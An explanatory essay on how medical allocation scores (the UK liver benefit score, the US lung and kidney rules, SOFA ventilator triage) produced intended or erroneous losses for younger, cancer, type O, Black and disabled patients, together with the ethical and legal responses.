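Subtracting the second row from the first gives 1,336 days for the older group and 712 for the younger. The median scores differ slightly from these figures because a median of differences needn't equal a difference of medians. The gap between the groups is 624 days, and 598 of those come from the forecasts without a transplant. The forecasts with a transplant hardly differ, largely because of the cap. A 30-year-old who would live another forty years and a 65-year-old who would live another twelve are both credited with at most five years.

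Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures how soon a patient will die without a liver. They find this ironic, since considering survival after the operation was supposed to be the main reason for replacing the older system.

Two invented patients, Edith, 64, and Finn, 30, show what a longer horizon would do. The figures are average years of life within each period.

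| | Edith | Finn |
|---|---|---|
| With a transplant, years 1 to 5 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| With a transplant, years 6 to 10 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| With a transplant, years 11 to 20 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Without one, years 1 to 5 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Without one, years 6 to 10 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Without one, years 11 to 20 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Benefit over 5 years** | **3.6** | **1.9** |
| **Benefit over 10 years** | **7.1** | **5.4** |
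| **Benefit over 20 years** | **9.6** | **12.4** |

Edith gets the liver under a five-year or ten-year cap, because Finn overtakes her only in about the fourteenth year. He gets it under a twenty-year cap, but a committee that wanted to count his later decades would have to forecast much further ahead than anyone can with confidence.

### Why the formula stopped at five years

The developers chose five years because they lacked data from longer follow-up. Their first models used patients who had joined the list or received a liver between 2006 and 2012. They extracted the records in 2014, so even the earliest patients had been followed for only about eight years.

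Forecasting survival without a transplant is harder still. Few people wait longer than two years, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a technical paper from November 2021, acknowledges a lack of real data beyond that point. The people who drop out of the data early also differ from those who stay. Under the old system, doctors generally gave livers to the patients in most need, so the sickest left the records when they received a transplant, before anyone could see how long they would have lived without it. If statisticians ignore this, waiting looks safer than it is. NHSBT's statisticians corrected for it in the original model by giving extra weight to similar patients who had stayed on the list. But this correction works only if the records include the factors that led doctors to transplant some patients sooner. If doctors hurried sick young patients to transplant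 for reasons nobody wrote down, the model would overestimate how long young patients survive without one, and the score would rank future young patients too low.

A patient group objected to the cap in 2015, but the scheme launched with it three years later. In a response that Narayanan and colleagues quote, the group warned that counting only five years "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. It added that the scheme did not account for what a long wait does to a young person's career and family.

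*Against Predictive Optimization*, an earlier paper by Angelina Wang, Arvind Narayanan and two colleagues, calls the underlying fault a target-construct mismatch, which occurs when the thing a model predicts (the target) differs from the thing its designers care about (the construct). The paper treats this as a recurring flaw in systems that use predictions to make decisions about people, because designers can almost never measure exactly what they want to know. In a well-known American case, software for finding patients who needed extra care predicted their medical costs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients looked healthier than they were.

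Checking the inputs would not have exposed either problem. NHSBT published the patient and donor facts used in the liver score, and a reader could have approved every one without noticing that the score counted survival only up to five years. Allen and colleagues followed good practice by testing the models on patients whose data had not been used to build them, but such a test can only show how well the models predict five-year survival, not whether that was the right thing to predict.

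### Cancer patients and a factor set to zero

Patients with liver cancer rarely received a liver through the score during the scheme's first three years, and the cap does not fully explain why. Narayanan and colleagues report that the model for survival on the waiting list predicted longer survival for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. The score subtracts this prediction, so a cancer diagnosis lowered a patient's priority.

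The cause is probably how the developers divided the data. They built one model from 3,859 registrations without cancer and another from 660 with it. This was reasonable, since tumour size matters only for people who have tumours. But the two groups also differed in other ways. Neither model looks absurd on its own, and the fault appears only when somebody runs the same imaginary patient through both.

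Medical software had produced a similar result before. A model that predicted pneumonia deaths rated patients with asthma as low-risk, because the hospitals that supplied the data sent those patients straight to intensive care, where they got better treatment. Researchers found the problem before any hospital used the model.

The way the models handled registration year may also have contributed. The models included the year a patient registered, so the developers had to choose a year for new patients. They used the earliest in each dataset, which meant the models treated a person who joined in 2018 as if they had joined in 2006, or in 2009 if they had cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant later found that the survival curve changed a great deal depending on the year chosen. Probably nobody on the list in 2018 knew about this choice.

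Clinicians have defended the low ranking in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues replied that young people with cancer tend to have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. If so, some of them should wait longer. This could justify a low average rank for cancer patients, but it doesn't explain why adding cancer to the same blood results should lengthen a person's expected survival on the waiting list.

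NHSBT's monitoring committee had noticed the small number of offers, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which writes the policy, agreed to set up a team to investigate. The team ran 14 simulations. Besides deaths and total years of life, it measured how often a cancer patient came first on the list. The 2013 remit had not mentioned a fair share for any group of patients, so the team was already working towards a slightly fuller aim than the written one. Revised models came into use on 4 October 2022, four and a half years after the launch. For the patients who missed out on a liver because of the faulty comparison, this was a specification error, since no one had adopted the view that cancer prolongs life.

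NHSBT made a smaller repair on 23 May 2023, when it set the effect of being in hospital to zero in the models for patients without cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that this factor had been a statistically significant predictor in those models, and that two committees discussed it before the change. A factor can predict survival and still be a poor basis for ranking people, because whether a patient is in hospital depends partly on how full the wards are and how far away the patient lives, as with the imaginary model that ranked Ben by his days in hospital. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still lists inpatient status among the 16 facts about patients, with no note that it has no effect in most cases, so it would mislead a patient who read it carefully.

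### Eight days in September 2019

On 11 September 2019 NHSBT introduced new schemes for kidneys and pancreases. An "unexpected and untested change" to the liver scheme went live at the same time and altered how many patients were named on the computer-generated list for each liver. NHSBT removed the change on 19 September.

This was an execution error, because the software departed for eight days from an adopted rule that had not changed. The harm is hard to estimate. At the scheme's average rate, about 18 livers from brain-dead donors would have come up for offer in that time, and some of them would have gone to emergency patients or children before reaching the affected list. A patient whose name was missing could have missed out on a liver without ever hearing about it. Once someone had found the fault, it was easy to fix, because everyone agreed on what the software should have been doing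 and nobody had to reopen the question of who should come first.

### Sarah Meredith's questions

The score became widely known through the case of Sarah Meredith, which the *Financial Times* reported in November 2023. She was 31 and had several genetic conditions, including cystic fibrosis. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she found out by accident that a score would determine whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors did not know the basics of how it worked. When she asked the National Health Service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She also learned that no doctor could override the score and that she could not appeal.

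She eventually found a web app that calculates the score, built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had studied the score's failures. By changing the age she entered, she could see how strongly it counted against her without needing to understand survival models. A hospital could offer every patient a calculator like this.

The newspaper also quoted Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, who said a patient under 45 could not score high enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHSBT replied that it was wrong to say no one under 40 could receive a liver through the score. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had done so, and another 285 had received a liver by other routes.

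That reply disproves the claim that it was impossible, provided some of the 133 were typical of patients on the list, but it doesn't show that younger patients had a fair chance. NHS Blood and Transplant counts 2,389 livers that went to named patients through the score in seven and a half years, or about 950 in three years at an even pace, so the 133 would be roughly one in seven. A quarter of the adults who join the list for a planned transplant are 46 or younger, but the age bands don't match, so we can't tell from these figures how far behind the under-40s were.

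In the Scottish records, older and younger patients had almost identical scores for disease severity, including the American MELD score, yet the UK formula gave the older group nearly twice the benefit. Some older patients could reach a score likely to bring an offer while they were still too well to qualify for the waiting list. Many younger patients had to become extremely ill to reach such a score. Age made no such difference under the American rules or those of Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries.

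### Did fewer people die on the list?

NHSBT and many clinicians defend the scheme by pointing to the number of deaths, since reducing deaths was half of its original aim. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and survival after transplant did not get worse. The ninety-month review also covers later patients. The table groups adults listed for a planned transplant by the year they joined the list. It shows the share who died or became too ill for a transplant, and the share who received a liver within a year.

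| Joined the list | Died or too ill within 1 year | Died or too ill within 2 years | Transplant within 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 11% | 14% | 65% |
| 2015/16 | 10% | 12% | 67% |
| 2016/17 | 11% | – | 71% |
| *New scheme begins, March 2018* | | | |
| 2018/19 | 6% | 9% | 74% |
| 2019/20 | 8% | 9% | 70% |
| 2020/21 | 12% | 14% | 61% |
| 2021/22 | 9% | 11% | 59% |
| 2022/23 | 9% | 12% | 60% |
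| 2023/24 | 8% | 13% (first half-year only) | 61% |

The early improvement was large. After the pandemic disruption, the two-year figure was back to about its pre-scheme level by 2022/23, though the one-year figure remains better than before. Patients also had a lower chance of a transplant by then, so holding deaths at the old level may have been an achievement.

It is unclear how much of this is due to the score. The same day the score came into use, the UK also moved from regional to national sharing, which lets a very sick patient in one region receive a liver from another. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that national sharing and a better measure of need produced most of the benefit. If they are right, NHSBT could change how the score treats age and still save nearly as many lives. Testing that would take a simulation of national sharing under a different formula rather than a before-and-after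 comparison.

### Was the age effect an error or a choice?

The answer depends on which half of the aim one uses. If the aim is the fewest deaths on the waiting list, the people likely to die soonest should come first. If the forecasts are right, many of those people are over 60, and a younger patient's loss to one of them is intended. If the aim is the longest survival from registration, every year counts, including Finn's fifteenth, and a formula that ignores it is a specification error. NHS Blood and Transplant's web page on the scheme, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, also gives both aims, more years of life gained and fewer deaths, but not how to trade one for the other. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, tells readers that such goals "can't all have an equal say because they would each pick a different person".

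The working group had tried to combine the two aims in a single number, but the cap made that number represent mainly one of them. There is little sign that anyone chose this outcome or decided that a young person's later decades don't matter. The cap was set at five years because the data ran out. The cap at launch is therefore best described as a specification error in the survival half of the aim. The warning in 2015 makes the error more blameworthy, because NHSBT could have measured the effect on younger patients before 2018 and either fixed the cap or defended it publicly.

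The 2022 revision is harder to excuse. The team rebuilt both models with patients registered or transplanted up to 2016, and extracted the transplant data in April 2021. By then, the earliest recipients had been transplanted fifteen years earlier. Most recipients had shorter records, but a longer horizon had become possible, and the team still kept the five-year cap. An organisation that keeps a known effect through a full revision has come close to choosing it, whatever its original reasons.

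The first half of the aim is also in doubt. The formula predicts that an older patient will die far sooner than a younger one with similar blood results. Younger patients lose out whether or not this is true. It could be true, since older people are frailer, but the prediction could also come from gaps in the waiting-list data, in which case the score fails to find the patients closest to death. People who defend the score because it prevents deaths should want the prediction checked as much as its critics do.

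Other losses under the scheme were intended from the beginning. It counts survival and leaves out how patients feel while they wait. In a joint response in April 2025, published as PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations asked for this to change. They included accounts from people who had spent years too ill to work, and from one whose itching made it almost impossible to sleep. These patients' losses came from NHSBT's choice to rank people by survival, not from a miscalculation, and the organisations were challenging that choice. They also raised concerns about the formula itself, asking NHSBT to review the age weighting and consider counting years of life beyond the fifth.

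NHSBT's official review seems to have accepted much of this. PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis (a liver disease often diagnosed in a patient's twenties or thirties), responded to a draft in September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS* says the draft recommended that a revised scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable, should base the score on need and include quality of life, and should give patients an appeals process. The draft also acknowledged that changes agreed more than five years earlier had never been implemented. Until a new system has been shown to work, the charity wants local doctors to keep control of livers from donors whose hearts have stopped, because some of them have used these livers to help patients whom the national score leaves waiting.

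A score based on need would change the formula's aim as well as repair it. It would drop the forecast of survival after transplant, along with the five-year cap on that forecast. But Finn's later decades would still not count, so he would gain only if the new measure of need stopped treating his age as a sign that he could wait. Narayanan and colleagues suggest other remedies, including better data and a formula that must keep the ages of recipients within limits set by society. They are wary of just deleting age, since removing a sensitive variable from a model often fails to remove its effect.

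The formula had apparently not changed by the end of 2025. The policy that took effect on 3 October still ranks most patients by the Transplant Benefit Score. That December, Manas (2025) told transplant staff in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation.

### Lungs for people with blood type O

The US lung score's aim was clearer at the point where it went wrong, because its blood-type points exist to compensate patients who are hard to match. Patients with type O blood can take lungs only from type O donors, but those lungs can go to patients of any blood type, so type O patients have to share their only supply with everyone else. The older rules partly protected them by offering lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type. The score that replaced those rules in March 2023 relied on points instead, so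 this protection depended on how many points type O patients received.

The OPTN used simulations to work out how large a bonus type O patients needed, but the simulations did not screen out incompatible blood types. Type O patients can only receive lungs from type O donors, and somewhat under half of Americans have type O blood. In the simulations, type O patients could compete for lungs from every donor. Type AB patients gained nothing from the missing screen because they are compatible with every donor anyway. The simulations would therefore have exaggerated type O patients' chances more than anyone else's, and made a small bonus look sufficient.

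Real patients then went through the same ranking with the screen in place. In the first six months, the number of lung transplants rose from 1,387 to 1,543, but the number for people with type O fell from 646 to 601. Transplants for everyone else rose by 27%, from 741 to 942. If type O patients had kept their earlier share, they would have had about 719 transplants, or 118 more than they got. Many of these patients would have stayed alive and received lungs later, so the 118 is not a count of deaths. The drop of 45 transplants could by itself be chance, but the fall in type O patients' share, from 47% to 39%, is much too large to be.

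Monitoring after the launch revealed the problem, and on 27 September 2023 the OPTN changed the rating scale to give type O patients a larger advantage over other patients. The fix came about six months after launch, compared with four and a half years for cancer patients in the UK. The OPTN was probably faster partly because it had less to argue about. It had meant the points to make up for a biological disadvantage, and the results showed that they didn't. The UK team had to decide how many livers cancer patients should get before it could tell whether its fix had worked.

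The loss came from an unusual specification error. The software that ranked real patients did exactly what the policy required, so an engineer comparing the two would have found nothing wrong. Board members knew how many points the blood-type scale assigned when they voted for it, but not what effect those points would have. They voted for it as a means to fair access, relying on a simulation in which patients could receive lungs that would have killed them.

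People disputed whether type O patients had heard about this soon enough. Waiting to confirm an early signal can be justified, since a false alarm could frighten people who have no safer option. But a patient who knew in the summer of 2023 could have asked about joining a second hospital's list, or about accepting lungs that their surgeon would normally turn down. By the time the OPTN had finished its repair, those choices were much less useful. The new scale helped type O patients who were still waiting, but not those who had already died or become too ill for a transplant. Since the lung score has no points for waiting time, the OPTN also could not credit anyone with the months they had lost.

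### A race adjustment that delayed kidney patients

The OPTN could do that for kidneys, where time on the list counts heavily. American adults start to build up waiting time when they begin dialysis or when their kidneys filter 20 millilitres of blood per minute or less, adjusted to a standard body size. Healthy young adults filter around 100. Measuring this rate directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine in the blood with an equation that also takes age and sex into account. For about two decades the standard equations also included race. Laboratories multiplied a Black patient's result by 1.21 under the older equation or 1.16 under one from 2009.

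Suppose a Black patient and a white patient have the same age, sex and creatinine, and the 2009 equation estimates kidney function at 18 for both before adjusting for race. The white patient starts building up waiting time at once. The adjustment raises the Black patient's estimate to 20.9, above the cutoff of 20, so the unadjusted estimate would first have to fall to about 17.2. If this patient loses three points a year, that takes roughly another three months. At the same rate, a Black patient whose unadjusted estimate has just reached 20 would start building up waiting time eleven months later than a white counterpart. The delay would be longer if kidney function declined more slowly.

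The adjustment was made openly. Researchers published it, doctors learned it in training, and laboratories often printed results with and without it side by side. It came from studies in which Black participants had, on average, higher creatinine than white participants with the same measured kidney function. Many doctors attributed this difference to greater muscle mass, an explanation that later researchers found poorly supported. Defenders of the adjustment argued that dropping it would make estimates less accurate and could lead doctors to withhold drugs or treatment that patients needed.

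That concern had some basis. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates of kidney function with direct measurements. The 2009 equation overestimated the kidney function of Black participants by a median of 3.7 points. With the race term deleted, it underestimated their kidney function by 7.1. A new equation, fitted without race, underestimated it by 3.6 and overestimated that of other participants by 3.9. On average, the new equation was about as far off for Black patients as the old one, but in the other direction. The direction matters a great deal to someone who needs a kidney, because an estimate that is too low brings them onto the waiting list early and one that is too high keeps them off it.

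Like the race adjustment, MELD 3.0's extra points for women correct creatinine for a difference between groups, but hardly anyone regards them as unjust. They reflect a well-established difference in muscle mass and move women up the list. The race adjustment used a social category as a stand-in for biology, relied on a doubtful explanation, and moved Black patients down. A rule against all group corrections would have removed both adjustments.

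Of the four explanations for Ben's death, this case is closest to the intended but unacceptable loss, though the fit isn't exact. The equation's race term was a known criterion, and the delay followed from it by arithmetic. But the researchers who designed the equation wanted to measure kidney function, and the OPTN separately chose 20 as the point at which waiting time begins. Possibly nobody at either stage approved a later start for Black patients, whereas the graduate rule had an author who wanted graduates to come first. The delay came from combining two decisions that each looked technical, and it was visible for years before the bodies responsible rejected it.

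In 2021 a task force of American kidney organisations recommended the new equation. The OPTN barred hospitals from using race-based estimates for the waiting list in July 2022. From January 2023 it gave hospitals a year to find Black patients on their lists who would have qualified earlier and to apply for the waiting time those patients had missed. According to UNOS, more than 14,300 people had gained an average of two years of waiting time by mid-March 2024, and over 2,800 of them had since received a transplant.

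To correct a patient's waiting time, a hospital needed old records showing that the patient would have reached an eGFR of 20 at an earlier date. Someone whose doctor had seldom ordered blood tests could have lost just as much time and been unable to prove it. The correction also came too late for patients who had died before 2023. Restoring time to some patients moved others down the list, so a kidney could go to someone with two restored years instead of the person who had been next. That person lost out compared with the old list, but the old list is a weak baseline for a complaint because it had put them ahead partly through an adjustment that the OPTN no longer accepted.

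## Which losses have triage rules been allowed to impose?

American kidney organizations took about two decades to drop the race adjustment, but pandemic triage rules drew objections within weeks of the first Covid-19 surge, mostly before any hospital had used them. Health departments had written down which patients they would turn away, and disability groups argued that turning them away was illegal. The losses were plainly intended, and most objections were about whether they were acceptable rather than about a miscalculation.

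### From organ failure to a place in the queue

Many American protocols relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). Intensive-care doctors developed it in the 1990s to describe how badly a patient's organs are failing, and its use in triage came later. According to an expert report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a Canadian group began work on a SOFA-based scheme, meant as a starting point for discussion, after outbreaks of bird flu in 2004.

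SOFA gives the lungs, circulation, blood clotting, liver, brain and kidneys each a score from 0 (working normally) to 4 (failing badly), so the total runs from 0 to 24. Kidney points depend mainly on creatinine. A reading below 1.2 milligrams per decilitre scores 0, and one between 3.5 and 4.9 scores 3. Brain points come from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which records whether patients open their eyes, speak and move when asked.

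At the eligibility stage, a doctor checks whether a ventilator could help the patient, and some plans also excluded people with particular diagnoses. A triage officer who isn't treating any of the patients then calculates the scores, so that bedside doctors don't have to choose among their own patients.

The model policy that the University of Pittsburgh published in 2020 converts SOFA scores into priority points, and patients with lower totals go first. A SOFA score below 6 gets 1 point, 6 to 8 gets 2, 9 to 11 gets 3, and anything higher gets 4. The original version added 2 points for a serious illness likely to shorten the patient's life and 4 for one likely to kill within a year. It broke ties in favour of younger age groups and then by lottery. New York's 2015 guidelines used random selection among adults in the same priority group.

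Under New York's triage rules, staff would reassess each patient after 48 hours on a ventilator and again after 120 hours, and could withdraw the ventilator at either point.

### Three patients and one ventilator

Greta, Hassan and Iris are invented patients who all need the last ventilator in a hospital that can't transfer anyone. Greta has heart failure and would probably live about three more years if she recovered. Hassan has had kidney disease for ten years, and a creatinine of 4.2 is normal for him. Iris was healthy until last week. The table shows their Pittsburgh points.

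| | Greta, 68 | Hassan, 45 | Iris, 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Circulation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clotting | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Liver | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brain | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kidneys | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **SOFA score** | **5** | **7** | **6** |
| Priority points for SOFA | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Priority points for other illness | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total priority points** | **3** | **4** | **2** |

Iris gets the ventilator under the full policy. (The real policy pools similar totals into colour groups, so Greta and Iris would share a group and Iris would get priority on age.) Greta gets the ventilator if the hospital cares only about whether patients survive this illness and so counts only the SOFA points.

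Three of Hassan's SOFA points come from a kidney condition he has had for a decade. If the hospital also disregards those points, his score falls to 4 and he ties with Greta. He then wins if age breaks the tie, and has an even chance if a lottery does.

Suppose Greta gets the ventilator, and two days later her SOFA score has risen to 10. Iris has survived on high-flow oxygen and still scores 6. Greta now has 3 priority points for SOFA against Iris's 2, and a protocol that allows withdrawal would move the ventilator to Iris. Each of these outcomes follows from some rule that a serious body might adopt, so the choice between them is moral.

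### Do the numbers count?

Most protocols aim to save as many lives as possible. The philosopher John Taurek rejected that aim in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his example, a drug can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who each need a fifth. Taurek would toss a coin to give all six an even chance of living. Each person would lose only their own life, so in Taurek's view the five deaths do not add up to a larger loss that outweighs the death of the one.

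The same choice can arise over time with a single ventilator. One patient may need it for three weeks, in which two others could have recovered on it, one after the other, in ten days each.

Derek Parfit replied in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that people add losses up because they give everyone's loss equal weight. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), tried to justify saving the larger number without adding. With one person on each side, a coin toss is fair. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses the coin, that person can object that their life made no difference to the decision. Michael Otsuka answered in *Scanlon and the Claims of the Many versus the One* (2000) that the second person breaks the tie only in combination with the other person on their side, so the argument still relies on adding. Otsuka may be right that Scanlon's argument doesn't compel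 Taurek to change his mind. But Taurek's view would have a rescuer toss a coin between saving one person and saving a thousand, which very few people can accept.

John Broome's position in *Fairness* (1990) is more useful for hospitals. He argues that when people have equal claims to a good, those claims should be satisfied equally. If the good can't be divided, an equal chance of getting it is a partial substitute. But fairness is only one consideration, and if a lottery would lead to too many deaths, it may be right to act somewhat unfairly.

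The loss from using a lottery depends on how much the patients' chances of survival differ. Say three people have chances of 80%, 20% and 20% of surviving with a ventilator and none without it. Giving it to the first saves 0.8 lives on average, and an equal lottery saves 0.4. A lottery weighted in proportion to each person's chance of survival saves 0.6. With survival chances of 60%, 60% and 50%, the three methods save 0.60, 0.57 and 0.57. Compared with choosing a patient with the best chance, an equal lottery therefore loses two lives for every five ventilators in the first case and one for every thirty in the second.

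This makes a strong case for lotteries between patients with similar scores, particularly since the scores are rough. Lotteries are also practical. During the pandemic, the University of Pittsburgh's hospitals used a weighted lottery to allocate a scarce antibody drug.

Supporters of saving the most lives also argue that everyone would choose that rule in advance. A person who didn't know which of the first three patients they would be would have a 27% chance of living if the patient with the best prospects is treated first, and a 13% chance under an equal lottery. The argument works well for people who really don't know their prospects. But a woman with severe lung disease knows long before the pandemic that she'll be near the back of the queue, and the rule lowers her chances so that other people's can rise. She may still have a reason other than self-interest to accept it.

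### Surviving the illness or living for decades

Whether to count the years a patient would live after recovery is a separate question. *Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources in the Time of Covid-19* (Emanuel, Persad and colleagues, 2020) puts saving lives first and treats additional years as a secondary aim. The case for counting years is clearest when two patients have the same chance of leaving hospital. If Iris could expect to live another 50 years and Greta about three, Iris has much more to lose.

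Opponents reply that Greta's three years are all the life she has left, so losing them would be as total a loss to her as death would be to Iris. They also point out that chronic illness is more common among poor people, disabled people and some ethnic minorities. Under a rule that counts future years, the effects of worse housing or medical care become a reason for refusing a ventilator. Such a rule is also hard to apply, because an emergency doctor who has just met a patient can estimate survival over the next fortnight much better than over ten years.

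The objection is weaker for patients who are expected to die very soon. If hospitals ignored everything after discharge, a patient with untreatable cancer and two months to live would rank equal to Iris. Many plans therefore considered only deaths expected fairly soon, often within a year.

A triage committee that ignores survival beyond one year because it doesn't want to rank people by life expectancy has chosen that cutoff deliberately. The designers of the UK liver score stopped at five years because they lacked data. Younger patients can lose out under both kinds of cutoff, but their losses are a policy in the committee's case and an error in the liver score's.

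### Taking a ventilator from someone who is using it

Emanuel and colleagues also defended withdrawing treatment, provided hospitals warn patients of this possibility on admission. Without withdrawal, people who happened to fall ill early keep the ventilators, even when someone who arrives later has a far better chance. Doctors may also become reluctant to try a ventilator on an uncertain case if they can't reverse the decision. Dominic Wilkinson and Julian Savulescu had argued before the pandemic that any reason good enough to withhold a treatment is good enough to withdraw it.

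The best argument against withdrawal is that it leaves a patient worse off than she is now. Greta is already being kept alive by a ventilator and would lose it, whereas Iris, if refused, would fail to get something she needs. Many doctors feel that withdrawal is closer to killing than refusal is, and some feared prosecution for it. Patients also need to be able to trust the person at the bedside. Under New York's guidelines, people who use a ventilator every day at home would have been assessed like anyone else once they entered an acute hospital, and some were afraid to seek treatment in case they lost their own machines.

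If Greta is offered a time-limited trial of two days, with a review at the end, she has less reason to expect to keep the ventilator. This answers the objection about broken expectations, but hardly the one about killing. A patient struggling to breathe also can't realistically bargain over the terms.

### How well does SOFA predict death?

All of these arguments assume that the score can identify the patients likely to survive. Raschke, Agarwal and colleagues tested this in *Discriminant Accuracy of the SOFA Score for Determining the Probable Mortality of Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia Requiring Mechanical Ventilation* (2021), using the records of 675 patients. When a patient who died was compared with one who survived, both chosen at random, the patient who died had the worse SOFA score 59% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and age alone was right 66% of the time.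 The Pittsburgh policy's bands therefore sorted these patients only slightly better than chance, and many people regard the use of age, the better predictor, as discriminatory.

The errors also differ by race. In *Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises*, Ashana, Anesi and colleagues (2021) studied 113,158 patients admitted to 27 hospitals between 2013 and 2018 with sepsis or acute respiratory failure. About a quarter were Black and the rest white. SOFA predicted more deaths than occurred among Black patients and fewer than occurred among white patients. In a simulated triage protocol, this wrongly kept 9.4% of the Black patients, about 2,600 people, out of the top priority group. Miller, Han and colleagues also found errors in the same direction in 2021, in about 112,000 intensive-care stays.

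Ashana and colleagues compared patients with the same SOFA score and found that the score meant different things for different groups. This is stronger evidence of a fault in the score than a difference in averages would be. Tolchin and colleagues found that Black patients admitted with Covid-19 to a Connecticut hospital system were more likely than white patients to have a high SOFA score, but that could be because they were sicker when they arrived.

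Creatinine is part of the explanation, as it was with MELD and the kidney equations. When Ashana and colleagues removed it from SOFA, the racial gap in accuracy narrowed. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, so more of them, like Hassan, get points for a long-standing condition. Differences in end-of-life care could explain some of the rest. If white families agree more often to stop life support, more white patients will die in hospital at any given score. The patients in this study were treated in years when beds were available, so nobody knows how large the error would have been in a real shortage.

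A committee that adopted SOFA to rank people by their chance of survival did not mean to rank Black patients below white patients with the same chance, so Black patients' losses from that ranking would come from a specification error. By contrast, states deliberately chose the criteria that disability groups attacked in 2020.

### American states rewrite their plans

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 bars recipients of federal money, including nearly every hospital, from discriminating against disabled people. In late March 2020, disability organisations began filing complaints with the civil-rights office of the federal health department (HHS) about state triage plans.

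The complaint about Alabama concerned a 2010 plan under which people with severe intellectual disability, advanced dementia or severe brain injury might be poor candidates for a ventilator. Guidance in Washington State suggested considering patients' loss of energy, physical ability and cognition. Tennessee's plan excluded people with certain advanced neuromuscular diseases. Some of these conditions reduce the chance of surviving pneumonia, but a doctor can infer very little about that chance from an intellectual disability alone.

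On 28 March the civil-rights office warned hospitals against using stereotypes, quality of life or a person's supposed worth. It then settled the complaints one by one. In April, Alabama agreed to withdraw the 2010 criteria, and Pennsylvania, whose plan followed the Pittsburgh model, stopped automatically lowering people's priority for particular conditions. In June, Tennessee dropped its list of exclusions and protected people who bring their own ventilators. In August, Utah agreed to stop using long-term life expectancy.

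The states kept SOFA, but several promised to adjust it for disabled patients. For example, someone with cerebral palsy who has never been able to speak would score lower on the coma scale even when fully alert. By the same reasoning, a hospital should disregard Hassan's usual creatinine level. These were negotiated settlements, and no court ruled on what the law required, but their terms were fairly consistent. States could let a patient die because someone else was more likely to survive the illness, but not because of a diagnosis on a list or a low opinion of the patient's life.

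HHS turned much of this into a regulation in May 2024. The rule prohibits disability discrimination in medical treatment, "including in the allocation or withdrawal of any good, benefit, or service". A hospital may not refuse treatment because of stereotypes, or because it believes a disabled person will be a burden on others or that their life is worth less. It may still refuse treatment that current medical knowledge or the best objective evidence shows to be inappropriate for that patient. HHS cited discrimination in crisis triage plans as part of its evidence for the new section, according to a memorandum from AAHD (2024), an American disability and health association. The rule also requires reasonable modifications to policies when these are needed to avoid discriminating against disabled people, which gives adjustments like Hassan's a firmer legal basis.

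A second provision bans any tool that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". This clearly rules out a formula that counts a year in a wheelchair as two-thirds of a year. It is less clear whether this national rule protects Greta, as Utah's settlement would have. A hospital that counts both her three years and Iris's fifty at full value hasn't discounted anything, yet Greta loses because of an illness that probably qualifies as a disability.

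The regulation has survived a serious legal challenge. Seventeen states sued in September 2024. Disability Scoop's *States Decline To Drop Lawsuit Threatening Disability Rights Protections* (2026) reported that advocates feared the case could overturn the whole update, including its protections in organ transplantation. Nine states renewed the suit in January 2026, and HHS eventually settled with those that remained. On 23 September 2026 the judge struck out the parts about providing services in the community instead of in institutions. The order leaves the rest of the 2024 rule in force, according to the Disability Rights Education & Defense Fund (DREDF), which had opposed the lawsuit. The judge dismissed the states' other claims without deciding them, so a state could raise them again.

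HHS has made two other changes. *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives hospitals another year to make their websites accessible and doesn't affect triage. A rule from autumn 2026, which DREDF (2026) condemned, removes protection from people with gender dysphoria, but the provisions on treatment and allocation still apply to other disabled patients.

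### Germany orders a law, then loses it

In Germany, disabled people went to the Federal Constitutional Court because there was no triage law. Doctors had only recommendations from their professional societies, which ranked patients by their prospects of survival. On 28 December 2021 the court held that parliament had violated the constitution by failing to protect disabled people. Reuters' *German court rules that the disabled must get fair triage treatment* describes a duty to ensure that overstretched hospitals do not discriminate when deciding whom to treat.

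The court accepted the current and short-term chance of survival as a criterion, but saw a danger that doctors would associate disability with other illnesses or with a poor recovery. A general ban on discrimination could not prevent this error, because doctors who make it believe they are following the medical evidence.

The German parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. Under its terms, as set out in Library of Congress' *Germany*, doctors could consider only the current and short-term probability of survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. Once a patient had a ventilator, nobody could take it away for someone else.

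Under section 5c, Greta's age and her three-year outlook would have been irrelevant, although her heart failure could have counted if it made her less likely to survive the present illness. If she received the ventilator, doctors could not have taken it from her to give to Iris, however badly Greta was doing.

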